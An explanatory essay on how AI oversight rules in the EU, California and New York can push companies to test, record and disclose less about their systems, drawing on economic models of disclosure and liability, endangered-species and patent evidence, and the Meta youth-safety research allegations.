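# When oversight rules lead organisations to make AI systems less inspectable

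## What inspection of an AI system depends on, and the rules that require it

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) largely by making companies disclose test results, technical files, accidents and sometimes the model itself. An oversight rule is any legal duty that exposes an AI system to outside judgement, whether by inspection, audit, disclosure, incident reporting or liability for harm. The European Union, California, New York State and New York City all have such rules, most of them only a few years old. Companies can respond to these rules in ways that lawmakers did not intend. For example, a firm can run fewer tests if it has to hand over the results, or describe its product as a different kind of system to avoid having to register it. Regulators met this sort of behaviour long before AI, in fields such as product safety, pollution control and securities law.

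Inspectability is how far an outsider with legitimate authority, such as a regulator, an auditor or a court, can find out what an AI system is, does and has done.

### Four conditions

An AI system can be inspected only if someone has tested it, records exist, it can be identified as one system under one responsible party, and an outsider can get access. Each of these conditions can fail for an ordinary product, such as the CV-screening tool that the European Commission uses as an example to explain who has duties under the EU's AI Act. The company that develops the tool is the "provider", and a bank that uses it on job applicants is the "deployer". Suppose the tool scores every applicant, the bank interviews those above 70, and an inspector wants to know whether the tool marks down applicants from ethnic minorities.

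The usual test compares selection rates. If 30 per cent of white applicants pass and 18 per cent of black applicants do, the ratio is 0.6, and someone should ask why. If neither company has made the comparison, the inspector would have to run the test herself. She would need the applicants' ethnicity, which the bank may never have collected.

Suppose the developer did run the test in March but discussed the result only by phone, then retrained the model in June. An inspector who arrives in September can examine the current tool but not the version used to turn people away in the spring. Without logs, she also cannot tell who got which score.

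Identifying the system is a less obvious problem, because few such tools are a single piece of software. One company's program may extract the text of the CV, a second company's language model may summarise it, and a third company's code may turn the summary into a score. The bank then applies its own cut-off. Each supplier can truthfully tell the inspector that its part rejects nobody. Any bias may arise only when the parts run together, and no one is responsible for the combined system.

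The inspector can lack access even when everything else is in order. The developer may have good tests, full records and one clearly named product, but keep all of it on servers abroad under a contract that forbids the bank to share anything. The inspector can still run invented CVs through the tool and look at the scores, but she would learn much less from them than from the training data.

Some of these failures are easier to undo than others. If a firm withholds its files, a court or regulator can order it to open them years later. A missing record usually cannot be recovered, and a skipped test can be run later only if the old version of the system and suitable data still exist. Most legal powers of inspection provide access, but testing and record-keeping happen earlier, inside the firm and largely at its discretion.

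### Discovery, privilege and two kinds of liability

Lawsuits can also uncover the facts, but only if somebody sues. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications policy agency, NTIA, notes that victims of discrimination by automated hiring tools may struggle to bring a claim because they do not realise, or cannot prove, that an AI system led to the harm. An applicant who does find out and sues will encounter four legal concepts.

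Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which a party must hand over relevant documents, including those that hurt its own case. It is broad in the United States, where lawyers can demand years of internal email and chat, and much narrower in most of continental Europe.

Privilege keeps certain communications, mainly those with lawyers, out of discovery, but it does not protect the underlying facts. The bank can withhold its lawyer's memo about bias in the tool, but it cannot make its existing hiring figures secret by sending them to the lawyer.

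Under negligence law, a firm is liable for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. That depends largely on what the firm knew or should have known, so an internal warning that nobody acted on is valuable evidence for the person suing.

Under strict liability, a firm is liable for harm it causes even if it took care. The claimant still has to show the harm and its cause, and in product cases a defect. NTIA left open whether negligence or strict liability should govern harm from AI, and US law has not settled the question since.

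### The main rules as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are AI components that regulated products such as medical devices depend on for safety, and AI for a list of sensitive uses that includes filtering job applications. The provider must put the system through a conformity assessment before sale, run a quality management system, enter the system in a public EU database and report serious incidents. *Article 18*, in the online edition of the Act published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years. *Article 19* in the same edition requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months where the provider controls them. *Article 74* entitles national authorities to see all the documentation and the provider's training, validation and testing data. They may see source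 code only if they need it to judge conformity and have exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient.

None of this binds the CV-screening tool yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published in July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model had gone on sale by then. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

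A provider may conclude that its product, although on the list of sensitive uses, poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. It must document that assessment, give it to authorities on request and still register the system. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but shortened the form, removing, among other things, the provider's summary of its grounds. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a European digital-rights group, counts the survival of the register as a major rollback prevented, but objects that the duty is weaker than before. The Omnibus also changed the rules for customers who turn another developer's general tool into a high-risk one and thereby become its provider. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original developer must give them documentation, details of known failure modes and technical access for testing,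 unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be put to high-risk use.

Different rules have applied to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, since August 2025. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents these powers as a reserve for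 cases where "technical compliance dialogues" with providers fall short. For most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office search premises, question staff, and order the company to explain the system and retain data.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models. The law defines these models, the most capable ones, as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish how they assess risks such as a model escaping human control or helping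 someone build a biological weapon, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, which will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the legislature replaced its own test for large developers with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must publish risk documents, as in California, but they have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. They must also file disclosures with the state, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

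Both state laws face federal pressure, because an executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). No comparable federal statute exists. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

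New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower, and it is the only one of these rules that already applies to the CV-screening tool. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the ratio of selection rates described above, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the audit, though few employers have, and must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

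The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defect causes death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It also makes defects easier to prove when a company withholds evidence. It does not count discrimination alone as damage, so the rejected applicant would have to rely on other law.

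### Avoidance, evasion and ordinary secrecy

Lawful avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that a duty does not arise. A developer lawfully avoids the AI Act's duties if it leaves the design of its CV tool unchanged after 2 December 2027 to keep the exemption for older systems. Unlawful evasion means escaping a duty that does apply, by concealment or false statement. The same developer would evade the Act if it rebuilt the tool in 2028, kept the old version number and told the authority that nothing had changed. The distinction is not always this clear, because the Act leaves much to the provider's judgement. A developer who registers a tool as posing no significant risk may be right, honestly mistaken or lying, and the database entry can look the same in every case.

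Much of the opacity in AI systems would exist even without oversight rules. Developers hide training data from competitors and guard their models against theft. Busy engineers write poor notes. No one can yet fully explain why a large neural network scored one CV at 64 and another at 71. An inspector who finds no records therefore cannot assume that a rule is the cause. To show that it is, the inspector would have to compare what the firm tested, wrote down and showed with what it would have done without the rule, which can seldom be observed.

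Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should adopt "process" regulation early, because it generates the evidence that later decisions need. Process regulation governs how developers work and includes duties to register, assess and document, while "substantive" regulation limits what developers may do with their systems. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration threshold practically negligible, since the worst they foresee is that some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. That seems right for companies that don't try to avoid the rule, but it leaves out those that change what they build, test or write down so that less of it falls under the rule. They also recognise that fear of lawsuits leads firms to suppress documents, but they attribute this to the absence of documentation duties.

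An AI system can become easier for outsiders to inspect even when its developer tests it less. For example, a developer might run ten bias tests a year and share none of the results. If a law then requires it to publish every result and it cuts back to four tests, outsiders see four results instead of none, although the developer, which is best placed to fix the tool, knows less about it. But if the developer had been sharing five of its ten results with customers and researchers, and a new liability rule led it to run four tests and share one, both the developer and the public would know less. The developer drops six tests in both cases, so telling them apart also requires knowing what outsiders could see before.

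## Why a firm may prefer not to know: the economics of testing

A test can hurt the firm that runs it. If the result is bad and the law requires the firm to publish it, the firm loses customers. If the firm keeps the result on file and the product later injures someone, a court can use the file as evidence that the firm knew about the problem. A firm that expects this may decide not to test. This is a form of information avoidance, which means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would create a duty or a liability. Economists have modelled this decision since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary consumer products, and their models show fairly precisely when a rule reduces testing.

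### How a duty to disclose makes ignorance believable

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, compared sellers who must disclose whatever they learn about quality with sellers who may keep quiet. They found, in a result they called paradoxical, that sellers test and disclose when disclosure is voluntary but can fail to do so when it is mandatory.

The explanation is that buyers interpret a seller's silence differently when disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free in this model, so when disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a poor result. The seller therefore does better to test and publish. When disclosure is mandatory, a law-abiding seller who says nothing cannot have tested, so buyers treat its product as average. A seller that would lose more from a bad result than it would gain from a good one then prefers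 not to test.

Tests cost money, and Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, added a testing cost, k, that differs between firms. Each firm in their model makes its own product, which causes its buyer an expected harm h. At first the firm knows only how h varies across products. It can pay k to learn its own h, and can then prove the figure to buyers. Buyers cannot see h, k or whether the firm has tested. A buyer purchases if the product is worth at least its price plus the harm she expects, so the firm's profit, π(h), falls as known harm rises. The model starts with nobody liable for the harm.

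Suppose disclosure is mandatory. A firm that tests must publish h and earns π(h), whatever the result. A firm that does not test earns π(E(h)), where E(h) is the average harm across all products, because buyers conclude from its silence that it knows no more than they do. The value of the test is the average profit with it minus the profit without it:

E(π(h)) − π(E(h))

The firm tests if this is at least k.

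If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Buyers can't tell whether a silent firm never tested or is hiding a bad result, so they expect its product to be somewhat more harmful than average. Polinsky and Shavell write this expected harm as E(h|N), where h is the level of harm and N is nondisclosure. A firm that tests and finds h lower than E(h|N) publishes the result and earns more. If h is higher, it stays silent and earns a profit of π(E(h|N)), the same as if it had not tested. The test is therefore worth the extra profit from good results, weighted by how likely they are.

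A test is always worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. The firm can withhold bad results, and it gains more from disclosing good ones because buyers suspect any firm that stays silent.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms with bad test results can stay silent because some other silent firms really have not tested. If every firm knew its own risk, according to an older argument, silence would "unravel": the safest silent firms would publish to escape being judged by the average, then the next safest, until only the worst firm said nothing. In the model, this process stops early because the untested firms have a lower average risk than the firms hiding bad results, and outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart. The untested firms would like to prove that they have not tested, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can certify this.

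### A worked example

Suppose that buyers value a product at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, that it costs nothing to make, and that its harm, h, is either 0 or 0.4 with equal chance. At price p, a share 1 − p − h of buyers purchase it. The firm's best price is (1 − h)/2, which gives a profit of (1 − h)²/4. The profit is 0.25 for a harmless product, 0.09 for a harmful one, and 0.16 for an untested one if buyers expect the average harm of 0.2.

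Under mandatory disclosure, a good result adds 0.09 to the firm's profit and a bad result takes away 0.07. On average, testing raises profit by 0.01, to 0.17. Under voluntary disclosure, a bad result doesn't reduce profit because the firm can hide it, and a good result still adds at least 0.09. The test is therefore worth at least half of that, or 0.045. It is worth more if many other firms test, because buyers then treat silence as a worse sign. Its value is highest, at 0.08, when buyers take silence as proof of harm.

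Now suppose that testing costs 0.03 for half of all firms and 0.2 for the other half. If disclosure is mandatory, no firm tests, so there are no results to publish or inspect. If disclosure is voluntary, a test is worth about 0.058 to a firm, so only the firms with the lower cost run one. Half of those find no harm and publish, so a quarter of all firms publish a result. An inspector with the power to open files would find results at half of all firms.

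However, the duty discourages testing only at firms with mid-range testing costs. A firm that can test for 0.005 does so under either rule, so the duty only increases how many of its results are disclosed.

More testing can leave society worse off. Polinsky and Shavell define welfare as the value buyers get from products, minus harm, production costs and testing costs. By that measure, welfare in the example is 0.24 under mandatory disclosure, where no firm tests, and 0.23 under voluntary disclosure. When disclosure is voluntary, firms that find no harm and publish their results sell more, but silent firms sell less because buyers are warier of them. On average, the extra sales are worth about 0.005 more per firm than the lost sales, but testing costs 0.015 per firm.

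In Polinsky and Shavell's examples, welfare is sometimes higher under a duty to disclose test results and sometimes higher under voluntary disclosure. In each example, harm is either 4 or 6, and testing costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the rest. When 80 per cent of products have the lower harm, the same firms test under both rules, so the duty loses no information and gives higher welfare (0.79 against 0.70). When only 25 per cent do, no firm tests under the duty, and voluntary disclosure gives slightly higher welfare (0.163 against 0.15). Polinsky and Shavell found no simple general condition for choosing between the rules. A regulator would at least need to know what tests cost and how many firms would run them anyway.

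This argument assumes that buyers bear the harm. The developer of the CV-screening tool sells it to a bank, but bias in the tool harms rejected applicants. If the bank neither cares about bias nor fears a lawsuit over it, the developer earns the same whatever a test shows, so testing is worth nothing to the developer under either disclosure rule. Many of the harms that AI could cause also fall on people other than the buyer. In those cases, the developer needs another reason to test, such as liability or a direct duty to do so.

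The model also leaves out rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers an AI laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A warning lets defenders prepare, but a competitor can also infer from it how far the laboratory's research has got, and may speed up its own. More advanced laboratories lose more from this and withhold warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but also makes each one more likely to prompt a rival to speed up. An observer could easily attribute a laboratory's silence to fear of regulators when the cause is competition.

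### Paying more for what the firm knew

Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. The firm compensates buyers for any harm, so buyers need not care about h, and the firm loses nothing by staying silent. A test still has some value because the firm can set its price to match the compensation it will have to pay. In the worked example that value is 0.01 under either rule. Strict liability thus removes the gap between the two rules, but it leaves testing at the lower level. If customers can prevent some of the harm by using the product carefully, a strictly liable firm has a reason to publish even bad results, so that customers know what precautions to take.

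The results without liability also hold under negligence, because firms take the required care and never have to pay damages. This assumes that the firm chooses its level of care before it learns h, so a test never leads to a repair, and that the standard of care does not depend on what the firm knew. In practice, developers test largely to find things to fix, and courts do ask what they knew.

The following illustration puts repairs and knowledge back in. The numbers are invented, in millions of dollars. A firm does not know whether its product has a defect. Let

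- q = 0.2 be the chance of a defect;
- a = 0.1 be the chance that a defect leads to a successful claim;
- k = 0.5 be the cost of a test that would find the defect;
- F = 2 be the cost of a fix;
- r = 0.5 be the share of the risk left after the fix;
- L0 be the award if the firm did not know of the defect, and L1 the award if it did.

The firm tests if

q·a·L0 > k + q·F + q·r·a·L1

The left side is the expected bill without a test. The right side is the cost of the test, plus the expected cost of the fix and the expected bill for the remaining risk.

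| L0 | L1 | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Does the firm test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 100 | 300 | 2.0 | 3.9 | No |
| 300 | 300 | 6.0 | 3.9 | Yes |

If the award is the same whether or not the firm knew of the defect, the test barely pays for itself. With L0 at 100, the firm stops testing once L1 passes 110. If L1 is 300, a firm that found the defect would repair it, since the fix costs 2 and saves 15. A heavier penalty for known defects therefore makes firms more willing to fix the defects they find, but less willing to test for them.

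Making the test free would not help at an L1 of 300, because the firm would still face 3.4 with the test and 2.0 without it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, though, a free test is always worth running. Subsidising tests could therefore solve the problem that a disclosure duty creates but not the one that liability creates. The firm would test if the fix removed 90 per cent of the risk, because the total with a test would then fall to 1.5. That is not very reassuring for AI, where a developer can seldom show that retraining has removed a flaw rather than made it rarer.

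Raising L0 to 300 leads the firm to test again, because not knowing then costs it as much as knowing. Courts and legislatures can raise L0 by holding a missing test against the firm, or lower L1 by protecting firms that test and report.

It is uncertain how much higher L1 is than L0 in real courts, but there is some evidence that juries punish firms for having studied a risk. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a car-accident case. The versions varied in whether and how the company had analysed the risk. Participants awarded punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the firm, more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost. The verdicts were hypothetical, and they concerned companies that had studied a safety improvement and decided against it. A firm that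 tests, finds a defect and honestly tries to fix it might fare better.

### Monitoring that helps to prove the case

Knowledge can also raise the chance that the firm has to pay at all. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, named this problem and proved it mathematically. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed it for a firm that is strictly liable for its employees' wrongdoing. Monitoring staff lowers such a firm's expected liability because fewer of them break the rules, but raises it because the firm's records help the government detect and prove the offences that still occur. One of their examples is a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. In the case of the trading firm Princeton Newport, the government drew evidence of alleged wrongdoing from the firm's own documents and taped calls.

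Suppose five employees commit offences if the firm does not monitor, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each offence. The firm can expect to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the firm can expect to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm will therefore not monitor, whatever the size of the fine, and a larger fine increases the extra amount it would expect to pay if it did.

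The testing example gives the same result if testing raises the chance of a successful claim instead of the award. Suppose both awards stay at 100, but the chance of a successful claim rises from 0.1 to 0.3 once the firm has tested. The firm's expected cost is then 3.9 if it tests and 2.0 if it does not. Tripling both awards raises these costs to 9.9 and 6.0, widening the gap. In this case, higher penalties make testing worthwhile again only if they fall mainly on firms that did not test.

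Arlen and Kraakman distinguish monitoring from measures that prevent misconduct without making it easier to detect, such as tighter security at a warehouse. Strict liability encourages these preventive measures effectively, since the firm gets the full benefit of every offence avoided. By the same logic, a strictly liable AI developer has good reason to add a filter that blocks harmful answers, but less reason to log those that get through.

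Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to make liability depend on whether the firm monitored properly. If a firm that monitors enough escapes the fine, its own evidence can no longer hurt it. Courts must then be able to say how much monitoring is enough, which Arlen and Kraakman expect to be hardest where an industry has no standard monitoring technology, as seems true of AI testing. They argue that even a badly specified duty produces some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. But a firm that escapes liability completely has too little reason to limit a risky activity, so they favour a mixed system in which the law reduces high penalties, but does not remove them, for firms that monitor, investigate and report. They focus on deliberate offences by staff but expect the basic structure to suit accidents too, where strict liability governs the activity.

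### Liability and beta testing of AI

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about liability. In its model, a developer can release an AI system to a small group of users and study its effects on society before deciding on full release, which the paper calls beta testing. Without regulation, the developer does this too rarely because it counts only the harm it suffers itself. When a system's effects are moderately uncertain, it releases the system to everyone at once, even though a trial would be better for society. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, its interests match society's and it runs a trial exactly when it should.

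Liability encourages testing here because the developer pays the same whether or not it knew of the danger, and pays for every harm. In the notation above, L0 equals L1, and a is 1 with or without a test. Under those conditions the firm has no reason to avoid information, so the result cannot show that liability is free of the problem Arlen described.

A company also cannot pay more than it has. When Guerreiro and colleagues cap the payment at the developer's revenue, the developer still withdraws a system that proves too harmful, but it runs too few trials beforehand because it ignores any damage above the cap. In the testing illustration, a firm with only $80 million to lose would skip the test even if the court awarded $300 million in every case, because its expected cost would be $1.6 million without the test and $1.7 million with it. Raising L0 beyond what the firm can pay therefore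 has no further effect, and the worst accidents with AI could cost more than any developer is worth. Guerreiro and colleagues find that capped liability combined with a mandatory trial comes close to the best outcome. The main loss is a delay for systems that were safe enough to release immediately.

In a rewritten *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) have less confidence in liability. They allow for developers who sincerely believe that their systems are safer than society thinks. A developer that expects no harm does not expect to pay damages, so liability does not make it cautious. A tax on expected harm would have to vary with each developer's beliefs, which the regulator cannot observe, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. They recommend instead that the regulator limit the number of users at first, then allow or forbid wider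 release based on the results. This works without knowing the developer's beliefs. It also works when liability is capped, at least in the simpler case where the developer and society agree about the risks.

The 2023 version found that trials plus approval were not enough, because developers would still design systems that were too risky. The 2026 model starts from a finished system, so this problem cannot arise in it. The case for relying on approval alone is therefore weaker than the newer result suggests.

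Some developers limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, which gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos, partly to learn about its risks. Such cases fit their economic model, in which an unregulated developer runs a trial if it is uncertain enough about harm to itself.

### What the state can find out and require

Mandatory disclosure works in Polinsky and Shavell's model only if the state can tell, at least some of the time, whether a firm has tested. If it never can, a firm with a bad result can claim that it never tested, and the mandatory rule becomes a voluntary one. Polinsky and Shavell admit some tension with their assumption that private auditors cannot find out what a firm knows. They answer that the state can compel testimony under oath and demand documents under threat of criminal penalties.

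The worked example shows roughly how strong these powers must be. A firm that hides a harmful result earns 0.16 instead of 0.09, a gain of 0.07. If the state uncovers one hidden result in ten, the fine must exceed 0.7 to deter this, which is more than four times the profit of a firm that hides the result. Better enforcement also has a drawback, because firms test less when they expect the state to find the results.

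It may be especially hard to establish that a firm tested an AI system. A crash test leaves a wrecked car and an invoice, whereas an engineer can put a few hundred questions to a chatbot in an afternoon and keep no record. But many AI tests are also cheap, and firms run cheap tests under either disclosure rule, so a disclosure duty should do little to discourage quick checks. It is more likely to discourage expensive studies, such as a months-long trial with outside experts. A high L1, by contrast, can stop a firm from running even a free test.

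Developers also usually have some idea of how risky their systems are before they test them. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have private hunches about their own risk, buyers should take a decision not to test as a bad sign. Not testing is then less attractive than in the basic model, provided that buyers can tell a firm with a bad hunch from one that merely found the test too expensive. Usually they cannot, so they discount both firms' products equally.

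The state could avoid much of this by requiring firms to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could perfectly control what firms find out, a duty to disclose would have no drawback. Actual testing rules, however, are narrow. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and need not test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous. New York City's bias audit does not cover age or disability.

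A mandate guarantees only the tests that the regulator thought of, and the firm still chooses whether to run any others. The user trial that Guerreiro and colleagues propose depends less on the regulator's foresight, because real users run into problems that nobody predicted. It can still miss harm that builds up over years, and in their model the regulator still has to decide with some uncertainty.

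## Not testing and not collecting data

Some duties begin only when a firm knows a particular fact. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US law of 1998, for example, requires an online service to get a parent's consent before it collects personal data from a child under 13. If the service is not aimed at children, this duty applies only when the company has "actual knowledge" that a user is a child. A general chatbot with ten million users almost certainly has some who are eleven, but the company has no duty to contact their parents until it knows which accounts belong to children.

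Suppose the company could estimate users' ages from the way they write. The law would then require it to reach a parent or close the account for every child it found. To avoid this, it asks new users for their birth date and accepts whatever they enter. An eleven-year-old enters a false date, and the company's records list her as nineteen. A year later, a safety researcher at the company wants to know whether the chatbot has sexual conversations with children, but she cannot sort the conversations by age. She could interview families instead, but her managers refuse because the interviews would reveal which users are children. An inspector who then asks for evidence of harm to children finds none, because the company's records list no child users.

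In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a bad result hurts a firm because buyers learn of it. Under an actual-knowledge rule, the firm takes on a duty as soon as it knows of the result, even if no outsider ever sees it.

Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known of the patent. This doctrine, called wilful blindness, applies when someone believes that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. Carelessness is not enough, so the doctrine usually does not cover a company that simply never looks.

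### Landowners, engineers and house sellers

The best measurements of how people respond to this kind of trigger come from American forests. The Endangered Species Act restricts what owners may do with land where a protected species lives. Polasky and Doremus (1998), in *When the Truth Hurts*, modelled an owner whose land may or may not be habitat. The government has to show that the species is there before it can stop a development, and its biologists need the owner's permission to look. An owner who expects no compensation has nothing to gain from a survey and may lose the use of the land, so he refuses permission. If owners instead had to show that their land was free of the species before they could build, many would pay for the survey themselves.

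*Landowners' Responses to an Endangered Species Act Listing* (Brook, Zint and De Young, 2003) reports a postal survey of landowners in Colorado and Wyoming about a protected mouse. Most respondents had not allowed, or said they would not allow, a biological survey on their land. That fits the model, although some may simply have disliked having officials on their property.

Other owners changed the land itself. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so an owner who fells his trees young will have no woodpeckers to protect. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, used 1984–1990 data on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut the timber, and the younger the trees were when cut. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, found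 that owners were 25 per cent more likely to cut if they knew or believed that woodpeckers lived within a mile.

These two studies compare owners who faced the rule with similar owners who mostly did not, so they are strong evidence that people try to escape a duty that depends on a fact about their property. They are only indirect evidence that people avoid learning that fact, because the owners who felled early had a good idea of where the birds were and acted on it.

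Patent law is closer to the problem of testing. A US court can triple the damages for patent infringement if the infringement was wilful, which generally requires that the company knew of the patent. In the notation of the testing illustration, L1 can be three times L0. Lemley and Tangri (2003) argued in *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* that technology companies respond by telling their engineers not to read patents. This defeats one of the purposes of the patent system, which publishes inventions so that others can learn from them. Their account relies on what lawyers advise and does not measure how many engineers would otherwise have read patents, which are often long, vague and of little practical use to them. The instruction is still direct evidence that the law affects what companies do, because they would otherwise have no legal reason to give it.

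The American rule on lead paint provides much less evidence. Anyone selling a home built before 1978 must tell the buyer about any known lead paint but does not have to test for it. The standard form has a box for sellers who have no knowledge of any. A seller who ticks it may have chosen not to find out, never thought of testing, or not wanted to pay for a test. The form shows that the law gives sellers a reason not to test, but it doesn't show how many skipped testing for that reason. The law partly makes up for the lack of required testing by giving the buyer ten days to arrange a test.

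### Youth-safety research at Meta

The fullest record of such a dispute inside a technology company concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and sells Quest virtual-reality (VR) headsets. In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had leaked. In one study, 32 per cent of teenage girls reported that using Instagram deepened any unhappiness they already had about their bodies. The next day Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, emailed senior colleagues to ask whether Meta should change its approach to research on social issues.

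The Verge described the exchange in *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* (2026, republished by Digitpatrox). Zuckerberg wrote that Apple did not seem to study such harms and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He complained that Meta attracted more criticism because it reported more child abuse material. At least two executives replied that the company should keep doing some of the research. Guy Rosen, who led Meta's work on platform integrity, then listed options, from putting the sensitive research under central control to disbanding the teams. The executives recommended central control.

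The email is good evidence that Meta's leaders considered doing less research on harm because the findings had caused problems for the company. It is weaker evidence about the effect of oversight rules, because the problem Zuckerberg described was bad press after a leak.

In September 2025, four years after the Haugen leak, six current and former Meta employees gave documents and sworn statements to Congress and two federal agencies. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive research after the leak. According to *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), they said the aim was to "establish plausible deniability" about the effects of VR on young users.

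*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* gives the most specific account. In these written answers to senators, Sattizahn, who spent six years as a researcher at Meta, wrote that lawyers often told him a study could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge. They let other studies continue only if he collected less incriminating data, and they ruled out some kinds of analysis because the results might make a product look harmful. After one of his studies linked VR to emotional and psychological harm, particularly among women, a lawyer told him to remove every survey question about emotion or well-being. By his account, she agreed that this was "ridiculous" but said he had to do it anyway.

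Ten senators from both parties wrote to Zuckerberg about the documents, in a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office (2025). The letter describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review for research on suicide, eating disorders, bullying and similar topics. Researchers could not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. When Meta's legal staff turned studies down, they reportedly cited "regulatory concerns" and reputational risk. The senators give as an example the company's effort to avoid actual knowledge of children on the platform. If that summary is fair, the actual-knowledge mechanism was operating at Meta. However, the summary is the senators' reading of an exhibit, and no court has tested it.

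Meta had reason to suspect that many of its users were children. In 2017, one employee estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of users in some virtual rooms were under age. According to another internal document, which the senators quote, 57.5 per cent of teenagers on Quest lie about their age. Whistleblower Aid (2025), the group that represents the six, says that Meta abruptly ended an approved project to improve age verification in VR after the project reached the company's top leadership. Sattizahn writes that a research director told him Meta did not invest more in getting accurate ages because it would probably have to remove many accounts, and engagement would fall.

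Even without COPPA, a company that cared only about its user numbers would have a financial reason not to check ages, because it might lose the accounts of any children it identified. COPPA adds a legal reason, because Meta takes on a duty when it identifies a user as a child. The documents made public so far do not show how much each reason mattered.

The two sides also disagree about an interview in Germany. Engadget's *Meta reportedly suppressed research about how dangerous its VR headsets are* reports that two researchers say they met a family in which strangers had approached a child under ten through a headset, in some cases with sexual propositions. The whistleblowers say that Meta then had the evidence erased. Meta replied that privacy law requires it to delete information collected from under-13s without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn says the team never interviewed the child,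 recorded nothing that could identify the child and had the mother's consent. An inspector who found only that records were missing could not tell whether a privacy rule required the deletion or Meta used the rule as a pretext.

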